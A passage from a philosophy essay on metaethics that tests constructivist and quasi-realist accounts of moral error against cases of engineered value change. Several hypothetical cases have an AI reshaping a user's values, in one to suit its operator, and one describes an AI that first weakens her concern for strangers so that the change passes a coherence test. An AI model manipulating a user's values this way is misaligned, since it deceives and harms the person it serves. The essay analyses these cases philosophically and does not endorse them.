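Any two of these values are compatible. If Nora gives up honesty, she can invent a story. If she gives up secrecy, she can tell her sister everything, and if she gives up openness, she can say that the conversation was private. Dropping any one value restores consistency, so consistency requires her to drop one but doesn't determine which. She also can't decide by comparing the values two at a time and keeping the deeper one, since no two conflict.

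Suppose we score each value by its depth, with 5 for honesty, 4 for secrecy and 3 for openness, and Nora must give up the value with the lowest score. Real values do not come with numbers, but any ranking by depth would work similarly. Nora gives up openness, which preserves more of the total score than giving up honesty or secrecy would.

Now suppose a colleague would profit if Nora were willing to lie. He never asks her to. Over several weeks he tells her true stories about the harm done by blunt people, teases her about her scruples, and introduces her to charming friends who lie about small things. By the time her sister asks the question, the weight Nora gives to honesty has fallen to 2.

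| Value Nora drops | Weight she keeps if honesty is 5 | Weight she keeps if honesty is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Secrecy | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Openness | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Nora now drops honesty and invents a story. She correctly applied the same rule as before, and nobody told her which value to give up. The colleague only had to lower honesty below 3, leaving the other two values unchanged. At exactly 3, honesty would have tied with openness, and the rule would not have determined which one to give up.

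It is hard to say where Nora went wrong. The drop from 5 to 2 produced no inconsistency, because caring less about something than one used to does not contradict any other judgment. Nora might have a higher-order norm that her convictions should weaken only for reasons she has considered. If she holds it deeply enough, the change fails her own test. But Street did not design her rule for conflicts to cover disagreements between such norms and ordinary values, and the colleague could have weakened the norm first.

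Street accepts this consequence. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, quotes her as writing that if "mere causes" radically changed a person's attitudes, that person's reasons would become entirely different. On this view, Nora's new readiness to lie is no mistake, even though her colleague engineered it, because dropping honesty is correct for her once it weighs 2.

### Who chose what Ines would lose

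In TIDYING, Ines lacked the time and money to act on both of her values, and the AI dropped her concern for strangers to suit its operator. A test for consistency alone does not rule out this change, for the same reason that it could not settle the choice among Nora's three values.

The constructivist can also judge the change by which value was deeper. If helping strangers had shaped Ines's choice of work, her friendships and what she hoped to teach her nephew, while the cello was a recent enthusiasm, the AI dropped the wrong value. The constructivist can say this without knowing who the operator is or what it wanted. If self-cultivation was deeper, the AI kept the value the test would have favoured, and the operator's motive does not make the result mistaken. If the two were equally deep, there was no fact about which one she should keep. Ines might then have had to make a radical choice,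 which the operator made for her.

However, it is doubtful that either value had to be removed. People often have too little time for everything they care about, and they deal with this by dividing their time. Ines already gave away a tenth of her money, so she had a view about how to divide it. Street says this kind of implicit judgment about trade-offs can settle a conflict. Maclure adds that seeking reflective equilibrium cannot remove every conflict, but aims to find answers that infringe as little as possible on a person's other values. By that measure, removing one of the two values was a poor solution when a budget would have preserved both. This seems to be the best criticism a constructivist can make of TIDYING, and it holds even if self-cultivation was the deeper value.

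A more careful AI could avoid the criticism by doing what Nora's colleague did. It could first weaken Ines's concern for strangers in need, until a tenth of her income seemed far too much to give, and only then help her resolve the conflict. The result would then pass the test. To object, a constructivist has to apply the test to Ines as she was before the AI weakened her concern, and critics doubt that constructivism allows him to judge the later Ines by the standards of the earlier one.

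### The ideally coherent Caligula

The deeper values in these examples have so far mostly been decent, but Street's account does not require them to be. In an example that philosophers credit to Allan Gibbard, an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, values torturing people for fun. He has thought through everything this involves, and learning more about his victims' pain would not change his mind, since their pain is what he enjoys. His judgment that he has reason to torture withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of all his other values.

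Street accepts that such a person is possible and, as Guardo reports, that he would have conclusive reason to torture others for fun. Her 2009 article "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" discusses Derek Parfit's milder example of a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain except on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight discomfort on another day. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of Street's readings, on which his preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting what he arranged. On that reading, his earlier self and his Tuesday self are in conflict, which makes him less like Caligula and more like Ines, whose earlier and later selves also want different things.

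Street grants, in reply to people who find her verdict on Caligula intolerable, that some conceivable agents have reason to enslave a race or torture a child. But she thinks that most real human beings have no such reasons. If we met someone who did, we would have reason to band together and lock him up. These reasons would come from our own values and would not depend on convincing him of anything. According to Street, similarities in what human beings have reason to do depend on contingent similarities in their values and circumstances, and therefore on a shared human nature.

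This reply makes Caligula much less alarming, since a person can be hateful and dangerous without having made a mistake. It helps less when someone has deliberately turned another person into a Caligula. Suppose an influencer completely reshapes a kind man's values. During the change, his remaining kindness conflicts with his growing cruelty, and a constructivist can criticize the cruelty on that ground. Once no kindness is left, none of his judgments conflict with the cruelty, and by Street's standard he now has reason to be cruel.

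### Whether valuing anything commits a person to valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard defends a Kantian constructivism on which Caligula is impossible, because every agent must value humanity and every other value must be consistent with that. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from the human ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. A person answers by relying on some description under which she values herself, such as mother, friend or scientist. Korsgaard calls these descriptions practical identities and thinks that reasons come from them. A scientist can leave science, but she cannot give up every practical identity, because then she would have no reason to do anything. She needs some practical identity because she is a creature that reflects before it acts, which is what Korsgaard means by humanity. Anyone who treats any of her identities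 as a source of reasons is therefore committed to valuing her own humanity. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are public, meaning that people can share them, so if a person takes her own humanity to give others reasons, she must take theirs to give her reasons.

If this works, Guardo observes, moral judgments would still depend on a standpoint, but some would be true from every possible standpoint. Changing Ines's values could not make those judgments false. If she now thinks the need of strangers gives her no reason at all to help, she would be mistaken by a standard she cannot avoid accepting, even in FACTS, where she heard only true evidence and fair argument. It would not follow that she must give away a tenth of her income. The bigot in RESCUE would also have been mistaken, whatever his most central values were, so a constructivist could distinguish his case from STEPS.

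Street denies that valuing as such commits anyone to particular values. In her view, a person's values come from whatever that person already happens to value. Constructivists who agree with her about this are called Humeans, and they can resist Korsgaard's argument in more than one place. Someone who enjoys food depends on having an appetite, but he can enjoy his dinner without valuing appetites. Likewise, Caligula may depend on his capacity for reflection without valuing it. And if he does value it in himself, he may think the same capacity in his victims is what makes them interesting to torture. Korsgaard would answer that he has not understood what a reason is. But she needs her claim that reasons are public to show that he is inconsistent, because the values he admits to holding don't conflict with each other.

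Street does think that one conclusion follows from every practical standpoint, namely constructivism itself. But she also holds a constructivist view of reasons for belief, and Guardo argues that on such a view some possible people would have no reason to accept her case for constructivism. His example is Shannon, who usually follows the evidence but makes an exception for conclusions that would severely depress her. Shannon is peculiar but still counts as a believer.

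If Guardo is right, even standards of evidence can vary with a person's standpoint, and something that changes a person's values might change those standards too. Suppose the AI in FALSEHOOD had also taught Ines to disregard evidence that would distress her. The studies would still not exist, and her conclusions about giving would still be wrong to the extent that they relied on those studies. But she might no longer have any reason to listen to the person who tells her this.

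### Shared historical standards

Maclure thinks Street pays too much attention to individuals. He compares values to money, law and soccer tournaments, which exist because people maintain certain beliefs and practices, but which no one can change alone. A man who refuses to treat others as equals doesn't cancel the norm he is violating, and other people will hold him to it. Maclure calls the source of such norms historical intersubjectivity, meaning the shared practices, disagreements and struggles through which people establish values over time.

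One of Maclure's examples is Canada's residential schools, which took Indigenous children from their communities, kept them from their families during the school year and forbade them to speak their languages. Few people now think this was acceptable. Maclure attributes the change in opinion largely to the resistance of Indigenous peoples. He doubts that Canadians changed their minds spontaneously or by following an abstract procedure.

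Maclure also shows how people can reason from shared values to new conclusions. In many societies, patients may already refuse treatment that would save their lives, and doctors may sedate dying patients into a coma to relieve their pain. He argues that people who accept these practices and value personal autonomy cannot consistently deny assisted death to competent patients with serious incurable illnesses. Those who disagree have to answer him from judgments they largely share with him.

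Maclure considers an ideally coherent Caligula conceivable but highly improbable. People acquire their values inside a moral context, so it would take something more, such as mental illness, to produce one. He concedes that his view offers nothing with which to criticize a society made up entirely of coherent Caligulas. Actual societies are mixed, he says, and their critics can generally find the moral resources they need. (He also acknowledges that the view still needs an account of moral progress.)

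A shared standard, like the reactions of Firth's ideal observer, stays the same when the AI changes what Ines values. Maclure can also tell RESCUE apart from a corruption, because bigotry violates the principle of equal dignity, which he regards as firmly established. His view offers less guidance about Ines. Her society probably includes people who admire generosity, people devoted to self-cultivation, and many who think that how she lives is her own business. They might or might not agree that she should see some reason to help strangers.

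The authority of shared rules is also a problem. Maclure says that these rules give people reasons to comply, even if other reasons sometimes outweigh them. But Caligula can ask why they give him any reason to comply, since he rejects them and nothing he values supports them. Maclure can reply that the standpoint of Caligula's society also counts. This is a reasonable proposal about which standpoint to use, but it does not reveal an error in Caligula's own.

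As with Firth's observer, an influence that reached enough people could change the standard. Maclure finds it hard to imagine people giving up the right to equal dignity except through some kind of seizure of power, but Nora's colleague made honesty matter less to her without using force. A mixed society would offer some protection, because people the influence had not reached could still object.

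### What coherence can and cannot detect

Testing for coherence works best when an influence has changed only some of a person's values. Suppose Ines now says that the need of strangers is no reason to do anything. But she still admires an aunt who nursed refugees, is still ashamed of once walking past a man who had collapsed in the street, and still teaches her nephew to share his toys with children he has just met. These attitudes don't fit her new indifference. If together they are deeper than the indifference, a constructivist can tell her that it is mistaken by her own present standards, without appealing to what she valued six months ago.

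This gives central values some protection. Someone who wants to remove one has to deal with everything it supports, which takes time and gives other people more chances to notice. Less central values are easier to remove without disturbing the rest. But bad values get the same protection as good ones, and incoherence is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong. A bigot who has begun to like his neighbour is less coherent than he was before. He could restore his coherence by giving up his prejudice or by learning to hate the neighbour.

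Coherence also becomes easier as values become fewer. Nora could not keep all three of her values, but any two of them were compatible, and a person with only one value can have no conflict between values. A drug that left Ines caring about nothing but the cello would make her more coherent than most people. Street's view does not imply that she ought to take it, since she would lose a great deal by the standards of everything else she cares about now. But if someone secretly gave it to her, she could examine her values carefully afterwards and find nothing missing.

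## Quasi-realism: error as what would not survive improvement

An expressivist could criticize Ines even if a drug had left her caring only about the cello, with no conflict among her values. On his view, calling her new outlook mistaken expresses disapproval of it, so he can judge it by his own values without showing that hers commit her to agreeing.

Blackburn discusses a question very like hers in *An Ethical Dialogue*. Suppose people ask whether one must give some percentage of one's income to charity. If they decide that one must, they think it is true that one must, and they have no further question about truth to settle. Someone who thinks people ought to give at least a tenth will think that anyone who denies it is wrong, and perhaps callous. If a relativist suggests that each side has its own truth, Blackburn replies that the relativist is avoiding the decision about whether to give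 a tenth.

Blackburn relies here on the deflationary account of truth, so error needs no special theory either. Bex-Priestley (2018) explains in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* that the judgment that stealing is wrong is mistaken if and only if stealing is not wrong, just as the judgment that grass is green is mistaken if and only if grass is not green. He admits this isn't very revealing, but he doubts anyone can say much more about error on other subjects.

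A quasi-realist can even say that moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks. *Gibbardian Humility* (Lenman 2014) uses the example of killing children for fun. Someone who says that this would be wrong even if he approved of it expresses his present disapproval and directs it at situations in which he would feel none. Similarly, a critic of Ines can say that strangers' need still gives her a reason to help, although she no longer sees it as one. He can deny that the AI changed what is valuable for her by changing what she values, which is much harder for subjectivists and constructivists to do.

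But the later Ines can defend her new values in the same way. If quasi-realists could explain error only as disagreement with the speaker, she could find fault with everyone except her present self. Quasi-realists also need to explain how someone can doubt her own current values.

### How an expressivist can doubt her own values

Bex-Priestley explains why doubt is a problem for expressivists by contrasting beliefs with desires. Someone who believes that the cat is on the mat is mistaken if it isn't, whereas someone who wants the cat to be there when it isn't has an unsatisfied desire but need not have made a mistake. Expressivists think moral judgments are more like desires than like such beliefs, so it is unclear what someone is wondering about when she wonders whether her own moral view is mistaken.

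Blackburn's answer in *Ruling Passions* (1998) starts from traits he admires in people who make judgments: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that defects in these respects lead other people to bad opinions, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. He can therefore suspect that some of his own opinions come from such defects.

Suppose Hanna, a magistrate who accepts expressivism, approves of jailing people who repeatedly travel without a ticket. She notices that a colleague gives harsh sentences because he has never tried to imagine what a month in prison does to a family. She thinks worse of his sentences, and then realizes that she has never tried to imagine it either. She can doubt her own approval without comparing it with a moral fact, because her doubt combines admiration for imagination with an ordinary belief that she might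 stop approving of these sentences if she were more imaginative.

Blackburn borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing their boat at sea. They can replace any plank, but they need others to stand on meanwhile. Hanna can likewise question every value she has, but not all of them at once. She relies on her admiration for imagination while she inspects her views about punishment. On another day she might rely on her views about punishment to ask whether imagination makes her too soft.

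Blackburn mentions improvement only to explain what people are doing when they doubt themselves. His view may resemble idealizing subjectivism, but he does not claim that improved attitudes make things valuable. Bex-Priestley likewise says that the best observers would believe moral truths, but not that their believing them makes them true.

The traits Hanna admires can conflict. Imagination may move her to spare the man in front of her, while coherence requires her to treat him like the people she jailed last week. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, points out that Blackburn's list gives no guidance in such cases. He suggests using the person's standards of judgment instead, because these can rank the traits. Allan Gibbard, another quasi-realist, also gives people standards for deciding when to trust their normative judgments. Such a standard might require Hanna to distrust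 any sentence she passed in anger. It is a higher-order norm, a judgment about how to form or revise value judgments. For an expressivist, it expresses an attitude, just as her views about prison do.

In a passage from *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that Lenman quotes, Gibbard considers how open to persuasion a person should be. Someone whom nobody could persuade would gain little from discussion, and others might shun her. Someone who complied with every demand made in the name of some norm would be open to manipulation. Gibbard suggests that it might be best to drift somewhat towards the norms of the people around us while keeping some firmness about our own.

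Improving oneself may also change one's idea of what an improvement is. Bex-Priestley imagines a hall of observers, arranged by how well informed and how sensitive they are. He most admires Irene, so when he doubts a judgment, he fears that she would reject it. But Irene may think that she could improve further, and if so, he thinks he should believe her. He follows these recommendations from one observer to the next until he reaches Edna, who would approve of no further change. If the series instead continues forever or goes round in a circle, the truth is whatever the observers keep agreeing on. Irene might also approve of two people whose own recommendations lead in different directions, much as Daniel's two reading orders did. Bex-Priestley hopes that none of his ideals would lead him towards becoming a Caligula, but the procedure does not prevent it.

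### Egan's argument

Egan accepts that this account explains many ordinary doubts. His objection concerns fundamental error, meaning a mistaken judgment that would survive every change its holder would count as an improvement. He argues that three claims a quasi-realist wants or has to accept cannot all be true.

The claim he calls No Smugness comes from Blackburn's remark about exempting himself. It is that no one has an a priori guarantee against a kind of moral error that other people can commit, meaning a guarantee she has before looking at any evidence about herself. Hanna may conclude that she judges better than her colleague after watching them both at work, but she may not assume it simply because she is Hanna.

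Egan also claims that people's stable moral judgments can be mistaken, which he calls Fundamental Fallibility. The ideally coherent Caligula is an example. No series of changes he would welcome would lead him to stop approving of torture, so his judgment is stable, but Hanna will certainly say it is mistaken.

The difficulty arises when Hanna asks whether she could be in Caligula's position. If her judgment that torture is wrong is stable, it would survive every change she would count as an improvement. But on Blackburn's account, as Egan reads it, her judgment is mistaken only if one of those changes would lead her to abandon it, so it cannot be both stable and mistaken. Hanna can therefore work out, without examining any of her values, that none of her stable judgments is mistaken. Egan calls this First-Person Immunity.

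Hanna cannot extend the immunity to Caligula. Whether his judgment is stable depends on what he would count as an improvement, but she calls it mistaken based on what she herself counts as one. He would refuse to become more compassionate, which she thinks he needs to do. So she has a guarantee against an error that he commits, which contradicts No Smugness. Ridge adds that the guarantee looks even more suspicious once she realizes that every other quasi-realist can claim it too. Ridge says that Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon both consider versions of this objection especially telling against expressivism.

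### Real and apparent improvement

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two claims about an entrenched value, one firmly fixed in a person's outlook. Egan's argument depends on the claim that such a value is true if nothing its holder could *recognize* as an improvement would undermine it. Blackburn rejects this claim because it would lead to the very smugness he wanted to avoid. He accepts only that a value is true if nothing that *is* an improvement would undermine it.

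Egan's wording shows the confusion. He first defines a stable belief as one that would survive any change the believer would endorse as an improvement, but when he derives First-Person Immunity, he describes it as one that would survive any change that is an improvement. He needs this shift to conclude that a mistaken belief is always unstable. Hanna's view might survive every change she would endorse and still not survive a real improvement that she would refuse.

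Blackburn thinks it may be a priori that whatever survives all actual and possible improvement is true, because improving one's judgment is naturally connected with getting closer to the truth. He compares this to Crispin Wright's notion of superassertibility, which applies to a statement if people could justify it and the justification would hold up under any further scrutiny. But the guarantee applies to everyone, so if a judgment of Caligula's would survive every real improvement, it is true as well. Hanna thinks his judgment about torture would not survive, but she has to admit that some of her own might not either.

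Blackburn illustrates the difference with a convert to the Moonies, a common name for members of Sun Myung Moon's religious movement. The convert approves of each stage of his conversion. If his approval were enough to make each stage an improvement, nobody could say that he had got worse. Blackburn can say so because he does not think the convert's approval settles the matter. He adds that self-satisfaction can be a symptom of decline. Someone who has become less sensitive may well be less troubled by his faults, since he needs some sensitivity to notice them.

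The convert's case also shows that "would survive improvement" is ambiguous. Ridge distinguishes three ways to decide whether a person approves of a change: by his current standards, by the standards he will have at the end, or by his standards at each stage. Suppose that before meeting the Moonies the convert thought that he should make up his own mind. He might have rejected the later stages of the conversion by his original standards, had anyone described them to him. But he approved of each stage by his standards at the time, and he approves of them all by his final standards. Ridge prefers to define stability by the person's standards at each stage, because only then is there no rational way for the person to abandon a stable judgment.

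On Ridge's definition, the convert's belief in making up his own mind was unstable, though few people outside the movement would conclude that the belief was mistaken. So approved changes can remove a good value as well as leave a bad one in place. Egan's argument concerns only bad values that survive, but losing good ones is at least as worrying for someone in Ines's position.

After this reply one might expect Blackburn to say what moral error consists in, but he declines. In his view this is a moral question, and an expressivist's theory explains what people are doing when they ask moral questions without answering them. If Hanna wants to know why Caligula is mistaken, she should think about what he does to his victims. It would be odd for her to say that he is mistaken because he would change his mind if he improved. Bex-Priestley reports that Blackburn finds instability an implausible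 account of error for anyone without pragmatist leanings, that is, anyone not already inclined to explain truth by where inquiry would end up. (Gamester thinks expressivists can say what correctness is, and offers a theory of it.)

Blackburn's silence is consistent, but it means that his distinction between improvement and what merely looks like improvement can't help us check our moral judgments. He leaves each person to use those same judgments to tell the two apart.

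### What the later replies give up

In a 2015 article, Sebastian Köhler argues that Blackburn has missed the point. Expressivists explain a sentence by saying what state of mind it expresses, so they need to say what state of mind someone is in when she thinks, "My judgment is stable, but it might be mistaken." Köhler grants that they can explain this thought when it is about somebody else. For example, Hanna can think that Caligula's view is stable but might be mistaken if she believes it would survive every change he would welcome, approves of being a different sort of person, and thinks that this sort of person might reject his view. When she thinks about herself, however, the changes she approves of and the ones she would welcome appear to be the same, so Köhler concludes that she would be in an inconsistent state of mind if she thought her own stable judgment might be mistaken.

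Ridge agrees that Blackburn owes such an account and tries to supply one. He thinks Egan confused "would" with "could". Ridge is confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he admits that it might not, because he is not absolutely certain that no fairy would hold it up. Similarly, he believes he would never find good reason to abandon his judgment that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, but he has not completely ruled out every far-fetched situation in which he would find one. He can therefore think that the judgment is stable but might be mistaken.

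Egan could respond by considering only judgments that no possible series of improvements could overturn, which Ridge calls hyper-stable. Ridge concedes that an expressivist who is sure her own judgment is hyper-stable cannot also think it might be mistaken, though she can think this about someone else's. But he replies that being so sure was already smug. Intelligent people have argued that nothing is good at all, and he thinks it would be arrogant to give their conclusion no chance of being right.

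Ridge also has to assume that expressivists can explain degrees of confidence in moral judgments, which he acknowledges is not a trivial assumption. Smith has argued that they cannot distinguish how sure someone is of a moral judgment, how important she takes the matter to be, and how robust the judgment is. Desires vary in strength, but strength alone cannot represent all three. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, depends on uncertainty even more directly. He proposes that someone who says "I believe that lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" is expressing moral uncertainty, and then asks how expressivists should understand it.

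Both proposals seem reasonable as accounts of ordinary doubt. But the doubt Ridge describes concerns evidence that someone might come across and would still assess by standards she accepts. In the Moonies case, the worry is that the convert's own standards have got worse. Telling him that he might, in some remote situation, meet evidence that would change his mind does not address that worry.

Bex-Priestley thinks that, in any case, Ridge has not escaped Egan's argument. The argument only requires Hanna to ask what would follow if one of her judgments were stable without her knowing it, not to be certain that any of them is. According to Bex-Priestley, an expressivist must answer that the judgment would be true, because she cannot consistently think of it as both stable and false. No realist has to give that answer. He concludes that quasi-realism fails in its original aim of letting an expressivist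 say everything about morality that a realist can.

An expressivist who accepts this result has to give up one of Egan's other two claims. She could hope that everyone's stable judgments eventually agree, or she could say that Caligula's are correct for Caligula. Bex-Priestley finds neither option convincing and gives up No Smugness instead. He still thinks any of his views might be mistaken, including his most basic ones, but he cannot believe he has a mistake that no change he would welcome could correct. This seems to him healthier than believing that one might be cut off from the truth for good, and he considers ruling out such despair an advantage of expressivism.

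His argument relies on treating the changes Hanna approves of now as the ones she would approve of at the time, but the two can differ. Suppose she approves today of working in a prison for a year and then getting to know some former prisoners well, which she could not do without the year's work. She also suspects that the job would harden her, so that by the end she would no longer see any point in getting to know them. Her approval of harsh sentences might then survive every change she would welcome when it came, but not the whole course she approves of now. She can think without contradiction that this approval is stable in Ridge's sense and also mistaken. Bex-Priestley avoids this result by trusting each observer he admires to choose the next, but Hanna has reason not to trust her hardened self in this way. She still cannot think that a judgment would survive every course of change she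 approves of today and nevertheless be false, so some immunity remains. But it does not cover the case she fears most, in which her standards get worse along the way.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons accept the immunity but deny that it is a problem. They argue that quasi-realists need not accommodate the thought that one might be fundamentally mistaken, because that thought is metaethical, not moral. They also deny that the resulting attitude to other people is objectionably smug. The first claim is hard to accept in a case like Ines's, because someone who wonders whether half a year of conversation has blinded her to other people's suffering does not seem to be doing metaethics.

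Lenman treats smugness as a vice of conversation. The opposite vice is having so little confidence that one gives way to anybody, and a good partner in an argument avoids both. Such a partner shouldn't demand more humility of others than they bring themselves, and this rule applies equally to everyone. Lenman thinks this is enough to answer the charge of smugness. But he also concedes a great deal. He denies that isolation from the moral truth, as Egan imagines it, is a genuine possibility, because expressivists do not think moral truth is objective enough for that. He imagines clever aliens on a distant planet whose morality we would find horrible, and he does not really want to call them wrong, just very different. Since we will never have to live with them, he sees no point in moralizing about them.

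Lenman also admits to being "pretty smug" about some of his convictions, such as that torture is wrong, and he doesn't think he is much at fault. Chamberlain likewise observes, in *Moral realism, quasi-realism and moral steadfastness*, that people refuse to doubt some moral claims even when they believe many others disagree, so immunity from doubt seems less peculiar to expressivism. But a person can be equally steadfast about whatever values an influence has left her with. Lenman himself notes that history is full of people who held beliefs he rejects with the same unshakeable confidence.

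*Quasi-Realism for Realists* (Streumer 2025) casts doubt on how much any of these analyses could establish. It describes a quasi-realist who reads "it is possible to be mistaken about whether something is wrong" as expressing approval of being willing to revise one's disapproval in response to new information. Streumer argues that reductive realists, who identify moral properties with ordinary descriptive ones, can make the same move. Even someone who thinks that calling an act wrong says that it has the property of being disapproved of by the speaker could say that mistakes are possible, and could connect that sentence to the same attitude. This view is very close to the simple subjectivism that seemed to make everyone infallible. If Streumer is right, a person who sincerely says "I might be mistaken" has shown that she is willing to revise her views, but not that she has a standard for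 telling good revisions from bad ones. Ines was willing to revise her views, and the AI in STEPS depended on that willingness.

### What Ines can do with the distinction

An observer who cares about strangers can say that Ines has declined. Her approval of each step in STEPS does not refute him, just as the convert's approval does not show that joining the Moonies was an improvement. He can explain his verdict by the traits on Blackburn's list. In TIDYING her values became more coherent, but coherence is only one of the traits he admires, and he may think she lost sensitivity in gaining it. He can likewise approve of RESCUE because the bigot came to notice things about other people that he used to ignore. Unlike a constructivist, he does not need to know first how deeply rooted the man's bigotry was. However, a bigoted observer could reach the opposite verdicts about both Ines and the bigot,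 and defend them in much the same words.

For Ines, the distinction is most useful before the conversations begin. She can see from it that she could come to welcome a change that is not an improvement, so her approval at the time will not be enough to show that things are going well. Like Hanna, she can ask herself what she thinks today of the whole course of changes, if someone is willing to describe it to her.

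Her ability to test the change afterwards depends on which parts of her outlook the AI left alone. In FALSEHOOD she may still care about accuracy, so she can check the studies, discover that nobody carried them out, and reconsider whatever she based on them. In FACTS she has no false beliefs to correct, but she can ask whether she has imagined the lives of people in need as carefully as she has followed the arguments. If she still admires imagination, this is a real test, because she could find that she hasn't.

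The test is much weaker if her idea of these traits has changed as well. "Sensitivity" and "maturity" are terms of praise, and people with different values apply them differently. The earlier Ines thought that a sensitive person would be moved by the needs of strangers. The later Ines might call that feeling sentimental and think that a mature person outgrows it. If she then checks herself for defects in either trait, she finds that she has improved in both. Blackburn's remark about self-satisfaction might make her suspicious of this result, but people also feel content after real improvements, and the former bigot may be just as pleased with himself.

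Bex-Priestley says that his guarantee covers only the person he is now, so he would have to inspect his past and future selves for incurable mistakes just as he would a stranger. The earlier Ines could therefore fear that her later self would be incurably mistaken, and the later Ines can believe the same of the earlier one, while each has a guarantee for herself. If Ines is the judge, the verdict changes when her values do, and an observer's verdict stays the same only because the observer hasn't been changed too.

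A realist may be no better placed to help Ines. He can say that she has moved away from the moral facts, but the later Ines will say that she has moved towards them. Bex-Priestley makes this point about Caligula by asking how a realist knows that the faulty moral faculties are Caligula's and not the realist's own. Quasi-realists can at least explain what an observer means by saying that Ines has declined, and how she could come to agree.

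Whether she agrees may depend on how much they still share. Lenman thinks that even people who disagree deeply almost always agree on a vast amount else, and that people should be slow to assume that talking is pointless. A friend who thinks Ines has declined can remind her of things they both still admire and ask whether her new life has room for them. By Lenman's rule, he must also be as ready to change his own mind as he wants her to be.

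## When every step looks like an improvement: a formal account

Blackburn declined to say what makes a moral judgment correct, because he thinks this is itself a moral question. Gamester finds that reply unsatisfying and says it leaves him "just a bit dizzier". Suppose someone wonders how attitudes like disapproval can be correct or incorrect at all, and a quasi-realist tells her to think about whether eating meat is wrong. Her thinking can lead her to a correct answer only if moral questions have correct answers, which is what puzzled her.

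He tries instead to define correctness without mentioning moral facts. He builds on Blackburn's idea that someone who doubts her own view suspects it would not survive improvement. His definitions are precise enough that we can work out what follows when someone else chooses which improvements a person makes.

### Chains of approved steps

For outlooks x, y and z, x is better than y by the lights of z if this follows from z's higher-order norms together with the non-moral facts. Gamester writes this as $x >_z y$. Suppose Hanna, the magistrate, thinks that better-informed outlooks are better, and two of her colleagues differ only in that one knows far more about prison life. That colleague's outlook is better by Hanna's lights, even if she has never met either of them. The definition uses the actual facts, so merely pretending to know about prisons does not make a colleague's outlook better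 by her lights.

A person takes an approved step when she moves from her outlook to one that is better by her own lights. Her norms and the facts determine whether a step qualifies, so she may be wrong about it. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, calls such a step a progression. A progression need not be an actual improvement, as with the stages of the Moonies convert's conversion. Trying to improve is not enough to make a change a progression. Someone who bumps his head while deep in moral thought and wakes up in favour of genocide has not made one.

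One outlook is accessible from another if a chain of approved steps leads to it:

$$x > y \ \text{ iff } \ x >_y y, \ \text{ or for some } z, \ x > z \text{ and } z >_y y.$$

Each step has to be better by the standards of the outlook it starts from, and those standards can change along the way. Ines can therefore reach an outlook she would now call worse than her own, as long as she takes the steps one at a time.

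A person's improvement set contains her present outlook and every outlook accessible from it. Some of these outlooks may be stable points for a judgment. An outlook is a stable point for the judgment that p if it includes that judgment and so does every outlook accessible from it. In symbols, with $[p]$ for the judgment that p:

$$x \text{ is a stable point for } [p] \ \text{ iff } \ [p] \in x, \text{ and } [p] \in y \text{ for every } y > x.$$

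Someone at a stable point may be willing to change her mind, but no series of approved steps would lead her to do so. Gamester judges that torturing puppies for fun is wrong, and he is confident that this judgment is stable. Having no view on a question can also be stable, and this is different from holding the opposite view.

Finally, an improvement set favours a judgment if every outlook in the set either is a stable point for that judgment or can still reach one. No approved step can then make such a point unreachable, but the person may not arrive at one, since she could stop early or keep returning to the same outlooks for years.

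### When a judgment is correct

Gamester's first theory uses only the improvement set of the person making the judgment, which he calls W. It is determinately correct to believe that p if and only if W favours the judgment that p, and determinately incorrect if and only if W favours the judgment that not-p. If W favours neither, it is indeterminate whether p.

He explains indeterminacy with an ordinary case of vagueness. It is fine to tap someone on the shoulder to get her attention and wrong to punch her there. Some touches in between are neither clearly permissible nor clearly wrong, and learning more about them would not help, just as studying a reddish-orange swatch would not reveal that it is really red. Indeterminate matters are those that inquiry cannot settle. If a person's approved steps could equally lead her to settle on p or on not-p, she might as well decide that question by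 tossing a coin.

Like Blackburn, he does not claim that things are right or wrong because our moral judgments about them survive improvement. He also does not need an ideal observer or an end to the process of improvement. A judgment can be stable even if the person could keep improving in other respects forever.

One might object that a person's improvement set could favour something false. Gamester replies that an expressivist can make sense of this by supposing that expressivism is wrong. If realism were true, for example, there would be no guarantee that the judgments a person would settle on match the moral facts. But if expressivism is true, the objector is imagining someone whose best efforts at moral inquiry take her away from the truth, and he counts it in favour of a theory that it excludes this. (His theory concerns what correctness is, not what someone is thinking when she admits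 that she might be mistaken. He says it can be combined with Beddor's proposal that she is expressing moral uncertainty.)

### Five outlooks

Let p be the judgment that strangers' need is a reason to help them, or "strangers matter" for short. Ines starts at A, where she accepts p, and judges each possible step by her norms at that point. At A, she approves of two steps. She could get to know how the people she helps live, which would take her to B. Or she could examine her own motives for giving, which would take her to C, where she finds mostly guilt and stops having a view about p. At B, she approves of bringing the rest of her life into line with what she has learned, which leads to D. At C, she approves of finding out what she cares about when she isn't feeling guilty, which leads to E, where she denies that strangers matter. At D and E, she approves of no further step.

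```
                  A   accepts p
                 / \
                v   v
  accepts p    B     C   no view on p
               |     |
               v     v
  accepts p    D     E   denies p
```

D is a stable point for p, and E is a stable point for not-p. We have to check each of the five outlooks to see what A's improvement set favours.

| Outlook | Its improvement set | Can it reach, or is it, a stable point for p? | Can it reach, or is it, a stable point for not-p? |
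|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D, E | yes | yes |
| B | B, D | yes | no |
| C | C, E | no | yes |
| D | D | yes | no |
| E | E | no | yes |

The set would favour p only if every row had a "yes" in the third column, and C and E do not. It would favour not-p only if every row had a "yes" in the last column, and B and D do not. So whether strangers matter is indeterminate for Ines at A. Gamester mentions this possibility in a footnote, where one person can reach contradictory stable verdicts by two different series of progressions. He treats it like a disagreement between two people that no inquiry could resolve.

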